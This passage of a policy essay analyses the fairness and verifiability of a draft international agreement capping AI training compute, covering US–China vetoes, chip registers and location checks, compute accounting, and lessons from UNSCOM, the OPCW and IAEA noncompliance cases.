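The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations applies only to new training runs, so developers that have already passed it can keep their models. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 such models existed in mid-2025. Many are free to download, so no government could recall every copy.

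A company that starts after the agreement takes effect may use at most about 10²⁴ operations to train a model. That is a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and a fifth of that used for gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). DeepSeek and OpenAI, which trained these models before the agreement, may keep running them and may train them further with up to 10²³ operations. This is 2.5 per cent of the original compute for R1 and 2 per cent for gpt-oss-120B, enough to adapt an old model but probably not to transform it.

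The newcomer's handicap depends on its methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could match R1 with 10²⁴ operations about 15 months after R1's release, and gpt-oss-120B about 18 months after its own release. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so a newcomer using the best current methods might already be able to match it legally. Both models are also free to download, so the newcomer wouldn't have to train its own.

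Catching up with the most capable models would be much harder. Their owners, mostly American companies, keep them private, and the draft's research restrictions would stop newcomers from finding the more efficient methods they would need. The US would therefore keep its lead in existing models, at least at first, but could no longer extend it by using its larger supply of chips to train bigger models. China would stay slightly behind but would no longer have to fear falling further back. Countries without leading developers would give up their chance to catch up with either.

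Some less noticeable definitions also favour particular developers. The draft counts an operation on 8-bit numbers in full, although it takes less work than one on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek saved compute by training the base model for R1 largely at 8-bit precision, but this saving would not lower its total under the draft. Counting 8-bit operations for less would create an obvious loophole, though, so the draft's choice seems reasonable.

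The definition of a training run is more troubling. It covers computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers it learns during training, but doesn't seem to include the operations an older model uses to write training data for a new one. A company with a powerful older model could therefore pass some of that model's abilities to a new one while staying under the ceiling. The coalition's technical body could prevent this, because runs above 10²² operations may use only techniques on its approved list.

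### Permissions and lighter checks

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. A Brazilian company that wants to train a language model with 10²³ operations, for example, must disclose all its training code and data. The inspectors can't take the data away, but the technical body gives the US and China all the information it receives, so the company has to trust the governments of its main competitors.

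American and Chinese companies need the same two approvals. But if China unfairly blocks an American run, the US can block a Chinese one in return. Brazil has no inspector with a veto and so can't retaliate in this way. In practice the draft creates three classes of state:

| | US and China | Other members | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New runs above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned | Members may act to stop them |
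| Say over other countries' runs | Veto between 10²² and 10²⁴ | None | None |
| Purchases of AI chips | Presumed approval | Presumed approval | Presumed refusal |
| Say over changes to the rules | Veto | May make recommendations | None |

The chip rules leave another advantage in place. The limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities applies to everyone, and members can normally buy chips from each other. But transferring chipmaking equipment, even between members, requires the consent of both the US and China. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build factories and then leave. Like the limits on uranium enrichment, the consent requirement has a real safety purpose, and it also protects the countries that already have the factories.

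The technical body can grant exemptions for work such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the 10²⁴ ceiling. Any council member can veto an exemption. Companies with a self-driving car business would gain more from an exemption for self-driving vehicles than countries that only buy the cars, so the conditions need to be public and the exemption open to any developer that meets them.

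The draft's most delicate exemption is for sensitive sites. Military and intelligence agencies may own large clusters that have nothing to do with AI and contain secrets they won't show to foreigners. The technical body could therefore give foreign inspectors less physical access to these sites and rely more on automated monitoring. It would still have to establish that nobody was using the chips for forbidden work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different checks for different sites might damage the agreement if countries saw them as unfair.

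Any member could in principle ask for this treatment, but the US and China probably have the most sites that qualify. A military site is also a natural place to hide a secret project. A fairer rule would let inspection methods vary but require the same chance of detecting a violation. It could also cap the share of a country's chips kept at military sites, since a government could otherwise move its best hardware there.

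### Who may change the limits

Fixed limits would soon go out of date, so the draft makes technical changes fairly easy. The technical body proposes them, and either the US or China can veto them. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's director-general can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The council appoints and can dismiss the director-general, so this emergency power is less independent than it looks.

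As long as the US and China are the only council members, they can amend the agreement whenever they both agree. Other members may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but amendments bind them whether or not they consent. Under the NPT, by contrast, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

A member that dislikes a change can't easily leave. It must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later works towards superintelligence, the remaining members may use force against it. Scher and colleagues have good reason to make leaving difficult, since one departure could restart the race. But the harder it is to leave, the more say members need over the rules that bind them.

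Requiring Washington and Beijing to agree on any change stops either from rewriting the limits alone, but it also makes the limits hard to tighten. If training methods kept improving threefold a year despite the research restrictions, the ceiling would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two to hold capability steady. A government that wanted looser limits could get them by vetoing every reduction.

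### Making the rules fairer

Equal limits are the obvious remedy, and great powers have accepted them before. START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, limited the US and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, which required large cuts from both. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of warships. Scher and colleagues cite both treaties as precedents for setting a limit below what states already have, but their own draft doesn't require anyone to scrap an AI model.

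Restricting the use of models above the ceiling would treat newcomers and established companies more equally. But inspectors would have to monitor what people do with AI, which is more intrusive than looking for new training runs, and the public would lose useful services. For models that aren't dangerous, sharing access seems a better way to reduce the inequality.

Setting the same limit for every country can also be unfair. The draft permits at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Twenty visits might cover every large data centre in a small country but only a fraction of those in the US or China. A maximum that rose with the number of chips a country holds would be fairer.

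Access to permitted AI could compensate countries that give up the chance to build their own frontier models. In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI's technical governance team suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters and having richer members pay more of the costs. South Korea's dispute over enrichment shows how weak a promise of access can be if the supplier decides later what the promise means. An AI treaty should therefore state how much computing each member can use and allow suppliers to withhold it only after a finding of noncompliance.

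The same post proposes banning imports of AI services from countries outside the coalition, partly because companies there could avoid the cost of safety rules and undercut companies inside it. This is a fair concern, but a general ban would also shield American and Chinese companies from honest competitors. Banning only services from developers that refuse inspection would achieve much of the same effect with less protectionism.

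Expiry dates give weaker members a chance to renegotiate. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it. Arab states used the occasion to get a resolution on ridding the Middle East of nuclear weapons. Once the treaty became permanent, they no longer had that leverage. Members later promised to hold a conference on the Middle East in 2012, but it didn't take place on time, and Egypt's ambassador complained that his region had been "tricked".

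The MIRI draft has no end date, and a good argument against adding one is that countries would prepare to race as the date approached. But its unequal provisions could expire while the training ceiling stayed in force. For example, the two-member council and the lighter checks could lapse after six years unless two-thirds of all members voted to keep them.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a better amendment rule. By a two-thirds vote, its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, provided that a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others both agree. The change then binds all members. An AI council of 15 states could similarly let ten votes change a threshold, as long as at least one came from the US or China. Neither power could block a change alone, though they could block one together. The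 US and China might refuse to join on these terms, and an agreement without them would stop very little frontier development.

### Can an unequal rule still make everyone safer?

Countries may reasonably accept an unfair rule if the alternative is worse. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* models the spread of nuclear weapons as a series of prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals. Each rival does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had armed. The superpowers can change the outcome with a mix of threats and bribes.

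Suppose two hostile neighbours each score 3 if neither arms and 1 if both do. If only one arms, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Left alone, both will arm and score 1. Now suppose that outside powers make both abstain but keep their own weapons, and that this second-class status costs each neighbour 1. Each still scores 2, which is better than before. (These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds as long as the cost of being second-class is below 2.)

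The case for tolerating unfairness is even stronger for anyone who accepts Scher and colleagues' view of superintelligence, since a catastrophe would kill people in every class of state. A government that thinks the danger is small will care much more about losing its AI industry. Much of the disagreement over fairness may therefore be about how large the risk is.

Even a grave danger justifies unequal rules only where the inequality helps to reduce that danger. The US and China need to inspect each other closely, because a secret project in either country could destroy the agreement. It is much less clear why both countries should have to approve a medium-sized training run in Brazil, when the technical body's own staff could check it.

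Other privileges may be necessary to get the United States and China to sign, even if they do nothing for safety. Smaller countries might sensibly accept them, preferably for a limited time. They will find it hard to tell how much they need to concede, because both powers have an interest in exaggerating what they require.

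## Gathering evidence that rivals can trust

When only one government can see the evidence of a violation, other states have to trust that it hasn't invented or exaggerated that evidence, or kept quiet about similar evidence against an ally. How much trust they need depends on how inspectors collect the evidence and who the inspectors work for.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that inspectors must confirm both that a state's declared AI work is what the state says it is and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six "layers" of checking, each of which could eventually verify compliance on its own. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

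The table compares these layers and some simpler methods, assuming that they work as intended.

| Method | Who holds the evidence | Can a third party confirm it? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and location records | Chipmakers, sellers and owners | Partly, by comparing sellers' records with buyers' | Customers and supply chains |
| Visits to data centres | The inspectors | Yes, if it can send its own inspectors | Equipment, layout, perhaps military work |
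| Rerunning declared work | The owner and whoever reruns it | Yes, if it trusts the computers used | Models, code and data, unless shielded |
| Security features in chips | The owner, using the designer's hardware | Only if it can examine the design | Potentially everything the chip does |
| Devices attached to chips | Owner and inspectors together | Yes, if it helped to vet the device | Data traffic or power use |
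| Satellite images | Whoever runs the satellite | Yes for large sites, using commercial images | Where the sites are |
| Interviews | The interviewers | Only by attending or repeating them | Trade secrets, private lives |
| Whistleblowers | The source and whoever the source tells | Sometimes, by following up the lead | The source's identity |
| National intelligence | The agency that collected it | Rarely | The agency's methods, the target's secrets |

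### Finding and counting the chips

Under the MIRI draft, each member has 120 days to submit a register of its large chip clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could compare the register with the records of the few companies that make advanced chips. But sales records are much better at showing who owns chips than where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the total.

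One way to locate a chip is to measure how quickly it answers a signal from a server whose position is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Rivals could each run some of the servers, which would let them check each other's results. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, and think the US could introduce it within about a year to police its chip exports.

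Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more cautious, because the chip identifies itself with a secret key and the result is worthless if someone has extracted that key. Much of the disagreement is about which opponent the method has to stop. Avellar and Grunewald mostly want to make smuggling more expensive, while Scher and Thiergart want a method that would withstand a government with ample money and skill.

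Physical inspections need the least new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, but warns that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. To monitor nuclear plants between inspections, the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

Inspectors also have to make sure they are looking at real equipment. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that inspectors were shown replica servers with copied labels in place of machines that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, examine the labels for tampering and verify their guides' identities. A mixed team would also help, because a rival is more likely to believe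 a count its own engineers took part in.

### Checking what the chips did

Knowing where the chips are doesn't show whether they are being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre's owner keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run. Inspectors verify the register, and the owner must then show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

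A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁴ operations, at half the chips' peak speed, needs about 560,000 chip-hours, so inspectors must account for more than 92 per cent of the month's total to rule out such a run. If the run could be spread over a year, they would have to account for about 99.4 per cent of that year's chip-hours.

Inspectors can check the register by rerunning some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. Suppose the jobs are of equal size, inspectors choose them at random, and a rerun always exposes a false entry. If 8 per cent of the entries are false, a sample of 50 will include at least one false entry about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.92⁵⁰). If only 0.6 per cent are false, the chance drops to 26 per cent, and inspectors would have to rerun about 500 jobs to raise it to 95 per cent.

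To rerun a job, inspectors need its code and data, which may be a company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides are confident won't leak, but Baker and colleagues list building such facilities among the tasks still to be done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a fingerprint, or hash, of all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short string computed from the data. It doesn't reveal the data, but it would change if the data did. Inspectors could later ask the owner to show that the declared jobs match the recorded traffic. The owner would keep its secrets but couldn't rewrite the record. So far the device is only a schematic design.

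Security features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, according to Baker and colleagues, but one side would have to trust hardware designed by the other side's companies. That trust is hard to establish. In July 2025, for example, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Devices attached to the chips avoid part of this problem because engineers from both countries can vet them together. Some would intercept data passing between chips, and others would measure power use to estimate how much work the chips had done. Both kinds could be fitted to existing hardware.

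Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could get around all three hardware layers without much more research, testing and investment in them. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure on-chip monitoring would take two to five years to develop, plus time to make new chips or modify old ones.

Until then, the MIRI draft would rely on inspectors with continuous access. If its technical body decides that the available methods can't give enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off. This is a sensible precaution, but the US and China could use their vetoes to protect their own data centres from a shutdown order, which other members couldn't do. Applying a published standard for "enough assurance" to every member would reduce this advantage.

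### Looking for undeclared work

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this works reliably for sites using at least about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller data centres start to look like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, and electricity records can help, but those records belong to utilities in the suspect's own country.

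Satellites are more useful when the ceiling is higher. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days, and satellites would probably miss a site of that size. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine set the ceiling at 10²⁷. Even 10,000 H100s would need more than six years to reach it, so a violator would need a much larger site, which would show up in pictures anyone can buy. A lower ceiling may be safer, but finding small sites takes informants and spies, so enforcement would depend more on evidence that outsiders can't check.

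Limits on research need even more human evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing for about half of the innovations used in two well-known models. The paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking research limits: eight aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, five at the use of declared chips, and three at stopping dangerous knowledge and models from spreading.

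Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. Both would be straightforward to introduce, as would employee interviews and signed statements of compliance, but checking chip use needs much more development. He considers unknown data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems become able to do most of the research, which would leave fewer people to interview or to report a violation.

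Baker and colleagues agree that the methods based on people need little preparation, but say it is unclear how well these methods work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The same programme could also catch more violations in open societies, because an engineer who reports a secret project risks a lawsuit in California but may risk prison in an authoritarian state. To correct for this, the MIRI draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families and counts retaliation as a violation.

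Interviews raise a similar difficulty. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials question researchers, and a researcher's home state may observe the interview to prevent misconduct. But the state's presence might also frighten the researcher into silence.

Scher's top suggestion for organisations that declare themselves is to have an AI system screen their code and report only suspected violations. Human inspectors would then see few trade secrets. Both sides would have to be sure that the screening always takes place and that nobody can fool or sabotage the AI system. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his mechanisms for surveillance, political repression or suppressing legitimate research.

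### Openness and the risk of attack

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms agreements. A state must be open enough for its rival to see that it is complying, but not so open that the rival learns how to attack it. When no level of openness meets both conditions, the two states keep arming, even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the disarmament of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the rivalry between the great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War.

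The MIRI draft's chip register shows how the trade-off would arise in AI. Inspectors can't count chips without knowing where they are, but a complete list of locations would also show an attacker where to strike. Scher and colleagues say that gathering chips in a few places would make them easier to disable if a member persisted in violating the agreement. A member that trusts the coalition may accept this, but one that expects to be falsely accused will want to withhold some information, which will make it look guilty.

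Better technology could ease the trade-off by letting a state prove more while revealing less. Inspectors can use signal delay to find a chip's general location without entering the building, and a hash to confirm a record without seeing its contents. But the methods that reveal least mostly need more development. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access, which is what a wary state fears. An agreement signed soon would therefore require more openness than one signed after several years of research.

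A self-serving enforcer can demand information it doesn't need. To check compliance with a limit on training compute, inspectors need to know how long the chips ran and on what kind of job, but they rarely need a copy of the finished model. If the agreement required them to tie each request to a particular rule, a request for the model itself would stand out.

### How monitors lose their independence

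The inspections in Iraq showed what can happen when an enforcer uses monitoring for its own purposes. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), created in 1991, had to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Many of its inspectors were specialists lent and paid by governments. UNSCOM relied on American help, including spy planes, and had some success. In 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

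In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, partly without the commission's knowledge. The US and Britain had bombed Iraq a few weeks earlier, just after the inspectors left. Some of the targets belonged to the security services that protected Saddam Hussein, and critics suspected that information gathered during inspections had helped select them. Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM long before these reports, so the spying doesn't explain all of its behaviour. But the spying gave Iraq a sound reason to refuse inspectors, and governments that wanted to end the sanctions could now also cite it.

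The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, recruited from a wider range of countries and paid out of Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but refused to trade information for them. The new rules made it harder to get experienced weapons specialists, because UNMOVIC couldn't simply borrow them from governments as UNSCOM had. When UNMOVIC inspected Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003, it found no evidence of the large stockpiles that the US and Britain alleged. They invaded anyway, and their own search afterwards found no such stockpiles either. Independence made UNMOVIC's evidence better, but UNMOVIC had no say over the response.

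Governments can also put pressure on the head of an inspection agency. The members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had unanimously given its first head, José Bustani, a second term. The US then accused him of mismanagement and campaigned to remove him. Bustani said the US really objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there and complicated the case for war. In April 2002 the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

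Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages. The tribunal held that international officials can't be independent if governments may dismiss them at will before their terms end. By the time of the ruling, his successor had been in the job for a year and the war had begun.

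The director-general who heads the MIRI draft's technical body would be at least as exposed. The draft lets the Executive Council recall the director-general without requiring grounds or allowing an appeal. The US and China would both have to agree to a recall, which gives some protection against pressure from either one alone. But both would also have to agree to a second four-year term, so a director-general who wanted to stay would have a reason to avoid offending either government. A single longer term would remove this incentive. The draft could also allow dismissal only for stated misconduct, after a tribunal had heard the case.

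A powerful state can also shut down a monitor. From 2009 a UN panel of eight experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea, under a mandate that the Security Council renewed each year. In March 2024 thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. The panel had been looking into reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for its war in Ukraine, so Russia was ending an inquiry into its own conduct. The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel stopped work at the end of April.

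In October 2024 the US, South Korea, Japan and eight other Western-aligned countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the UN panel on North Korea. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Russia cannot veto the team's work, but all the team's members are on one side of the dispute. Its findings may well be right, but countries outside the group have less reason to accept them than they had to accept those of a panel that included Russian and Chinese experts.

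An AI agreement could avoid this choice by keeping the monitor's mandate in force until members vote to end it. A state under investigation would then need a majority to close the inquiry, whereas Russia needed only its own vote.

### States that hide other states' violations

Monitors can be biased in which violations they keep quiet about. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by Carnegie and Carson, models a powerful state, such as the US, that discovers a violation and decides whether to publish it. In the model, country A has broken a rule against acquiring nuclear weapons, and country B is deciding whether to do the same. The monitoring state wants as many countries as possible to follow the rule.

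If B is certain to comply, or certain to arm, hiding A's violation achieves nothing, so the monitor publishes the evidence. If B would copy A, the choice depends on whether exposure would make A stop. As an invented example, suppose the monitor values compliance by both countries at 10, by one at 5 and by neither at 0, and subtracts 1 for hiding evidence. If exposure would make A stop, publishing is worth 10 and hiding at most 4. If A would continue despite exposure, publishing would lead B to arm too, and would be worth 0. Hiding would then be worth 4, provided that B suspected nothing and complied.

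B may well suspect something. In the simplest version of the model, in which each country knows the others' aims, B works out what A has done and hiding is useless. Carnegie and Carson therefore add uncertainty about how badly A wants the weapon. Their payoffs in the simple version imply that B will comply as long as it thinks the probability that A has cheated is below

k* = (Ω − b) / d

where Ω is what B gains from each country that complies, b is its gain from having the weapon, and d is the extra security it gets from matching an armed rival. If Ω is 6, b is 4 and d is 5, B complies as long as it puts the probability below 0.4.

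Carnegie and Carson contrast this with a monitor that can't hide violations, such as the IAEA. B can learn something from such a monitor's silence. Suppose B starts out thinking that there is a 50 per cent chance that A is cheating, and that a monitor would detect cheating 80 per cent of the time. If the monitor always publishes its findings and reports nothing, B's estimate falls to about 17 per cent (0.1 ÷ 0.6), and B complies. If B knows that the monitor would hide anything it found about A, B learns nothing from the silence, so its estimate stays at 50 per cent and it arms. Automatic publication also has a drawback, because others may copy a violator that is exposed and won't stop.

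The monitoring state in this model keeps quiet to protect the rule, but a government protecting a friend would keep quiet too. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the southern oceans that looked like a nuclear test. Many suspected Israel, which had joined the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. A White House panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many government scientists disagreed. President Carter wrote in his diary in 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test. Nobody has proved who was responsible. Carter could have worried about encouraging other countries to test, his relations with Israel, or both.

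A longer record could help separate the motives. A state that hides violations only to stop them from spreading should sometimes hide a rival's, because the reasons for silence in the model don't depend on who the violator is. A state that hides only its friends' violations is probably protecting them. An auditor would also need to know what the monitor did in private, which the model leaves out. In 1988, for example, the US avoided publicly accusing Taiwan, a friend, but still enforced the rule by privately pressing it to shut down work that could have led to a nuclear weapon.

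Even an agency with no stake in the outcome may receive biased evidence. Scher and colleagues note that intelligence from member states helped the IAEA investigate Iran and North Korea. If governments pass on tips only about their enemies, even honest inspectors will mostly investigate those enemies.

### Who sees what under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would let the US and China run their own checks and give both unfiltered access to everything the technical body receives or produces, so neither would have to trust a neutral agency. Scher and colleagues believe that neither government would accept less than this. The arrangement has a clear advantage when the two countries are checking each other, because a biased director-general couldn't hide either country's violations from the other.

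It works less well for everyone else. The technical body has no spies and depends on what governments choose to give it. Members must report any training run they discover above the thresholds, but the draft doesn't seem to require them to hand over intelligence about hidden chips or forbidden research. The US could learn of a secret cluster in an allied country and say nothing, and China could do the same for one of its partners. Each might catch the other withholding information, unless they had agreed to ignore violations by each other's allies. Other members would have little chance of noticing, because the draft gives them no right to see the same information.

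The rule against filtering also seems to conflict with the draft's protection of whistleblowers. The technical body may disclose a source's identity only when strictly necessary, yet it may not withhold information from the US or China. Suppose a Chinese engineer reports a secret Chinese training run. If the body passes on everything but the engineer's name, the Chinese government may still work out who sent the report. An American engineer who reported an American project would face the same danger. People inside the two leading AI powers would therefore have the least reason to trust the official channel, though they are the most valuable witnesses.

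A similar problem would discourage other governments from sharing what they know. If Japan gave the technical body evidence of a hidden data centre in China, China would receive it too, perhaps before any inspector arrived. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the usual rule among intelligence services that nobody may pass on information without permission from the agency that supplied it, but under their own provision the body would share evidence without the supplier's permission.

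A narrower rule could keep most of the benefit. The US and China would still receive all routine data, such as chip registers and camera records. But the body would keep whistleblowers' identities from both, and withhold evidence about a suspected violation from the accused state until inspectors had secured the site. The accused state would then see the evidence and could respond. A few analysts from other member countries could review the complete file under strict confidentiality, so that people without a stake would also have the information the two powers had.

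The agreement could also require a government to submit a dated hash of its evidence as soon as it suspects a violation. The hash would not reveal anything about the government's sources. If the government later made an accusation, reviewers could confirm that nobody had altered the evidence and see how long the government had waited before using it.

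## Deciding that a rule was broken

Even with good evidence, judges must decide how sure they need to be that a rule was broken. Suppose inspectors estimate that a company trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, 20 per cent above the MIRI draft's ceiling. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.2 × 10²⁴, and we assume normally distributed errors and no other evidence, the probability that the company exceeded the ceiling is about 84 per cent. Whether that is enough depends on whether the judges are more concerned to avoid convicting a company that complied or clearing one that didn't.

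A judge who wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes low should find a violation when

p > W / (W + M)

where p is the probability of a violation, W is the cost of condemning an innocent state, and M is the cost of letting a guilty one off. If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything over 50 per cent is enough. If a wrongful finding is nine times worse, the judge should want more than 90 per cent. Two honest judges could therefore disagree about the same 84 per cent. A government will probably set W high for an ally and low for a rival, so it can reach opposite verdicts in identical cases without misreading any evidence. Fixing the standard of proof in advance would take away some of this freedom.

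Judges may also agree on the facts but disagree about who is responsible. The accused government might say that the company acted without its knowledge, or that the overrun was a mistake it has since corrected. The MIRI draft leaves little room for these defences, because a member must not permit anyone in its territory to exceed the ceiling. Scher and colleagues also want judges to assume that unauthorised training beyond the draft's limits is aimed at superintelligence. This means inspectors don't have to prove intent, but it also makes a careless company look the same as a secret state project.

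### How the IAEA reaches a verdict

Under the IAEA's statute, the director general passes inspectors' reports of noncompliance to the Board of Governors, which must report any noncompliance it finds to the Security Council. But the statute doesn't define noncompliance. The agency's glossary defines it as a violation of a safeguards agreement (the agreement under which a state declares its nuclear material and admits inspectors), but the Belfer Center's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* points out that this is circular. Governments have never agreed on anything more precise, partly because they know that others could use a detailed procedure against them. According to the paper, the outcome of a case depends on the evidence, but also on the political balance within the Board, whether some states are willing to push for action, and unrelated international issues.

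By 2015 the staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported eight states to its Board for violations. The Board found six of them in noncompliance: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria. It did not find South Korea or Egypt in noncompliance, although their undeclared nuclear work became known while the Board was still deciding what to do about Iran.

### Iran, South Korea and Egypt

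| | Iran | South Korea | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | About 400 kg each of two uranium compounds, 30 kg of uranium metal, 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride for testing centrifuges | 154 kg of uranium metal, of which 3.5 kg went into laser enrichment | 67 kg of a uranium compound, 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of thorium compounds, some enriched fuel rods |
| Most sensitive work | Enrichment and plutonium separation | Enrichment and plutonium separation | Irradiating uranium and thorium, then dissolving them |
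| Duration | About 18 years | 1982 to 2000 | Before 1982 to 2003 |
| Sign of military involvement | Yes | No | No |
| How it came to light | An opposition group named secret sites in 2002 | The government declared the laser work in August 2004 | Inspectors read Egyptian scientists' own publications in 2004 |
| Board's decision | Noncompliance, September 2005 | Chairman's statement, November 2004 | Chairman's statement, 2005 |

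South Korea's lasers produced only 200 milligrams of uranium, enriched to an average of 10.2 per cent. It contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The IAEA's benchmark for a possible bomb is 25 kilograms, more than a million times as much. But the level of enrichment was more worrying than the quantity. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), enrichment reached 77 per cent, while most power reactors use fuel enriched to 5 per cent or less.

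South Korea had also misled inspectors. It refused them access to its laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003. It admitted them in March 2004 but didn't let them take samples, and it still said the laser programme had used no nuclear material.

The plutonium case took longer. Inspectors found suspicious particles at a reactor site in Seoul in 1997 and began asking about them in 1999, but South Korea didn't admit to the experiment until March 2004. Its scientists had dissolved irradiated fuel in April and May 1982, while its official accounts listed the fuel as still inside the reactor.

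The government said it hadn't known about any of this. The laser work involved about 14 scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute and had the approval of the institute's president. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the institute didn't tell its own ministry until June 2004 and seems to have thought it could conceal such a small experiment. Suspicion was reasonable because, as the Arms Control Association noted, South Korea had run a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s until the US pressed it to stop. After making its declaration in August 2004, though, the government cooperated, giving inspectors access to people and sites and letting them take samples.

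Egypt's failures were numerous but less alarming. It ran 16 irradiation experiments between 1990 and 2003 without reporting them. It also did not declare a pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium, which it had tested in 1987 but never finished. Its scientists did not extract any plutonium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Egypt's Reporting Failures 'Matter of Concern'*. Egypt blamed "differing interpretations" of its obligations and cooperated with the investigation.

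Iran had hidden much more. It had bought centrifuge technology on the black market and was building an enrichment plant designed for about 50,000 centrifuges. In 2003 it stopped inspectors from taking samples at a centrifuge workshop, then extensively refurbished the building before letting them do so. In his November 2004 *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, the head of the IAEA spoke of Iran's "past pattern of concealment" and a "confidence deficit".

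That same month, the Board dealt with South Korea's case and did not report it to the Security Council. Seoul had urged it not to, according to Dawn's *Seoul urges UN not to report it to Council* (2004). Summing up the discussion in a statement published by the IAEA (2004), the chairman said that South Korea's failure to report its work was of "serious concern", but that the quantities were not significant and nothing suggested that the experiments had continued. The Board treated Egypt in much the same way a few months later, and didn't even ask for the report on Egypt to be made public.

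The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) passed on 24 September by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Venezuela voted against it, and Russia and China abstained. South Korea, which had avoided a finding against it ten months earlier, voted in favour.

### Political favour or real differences?

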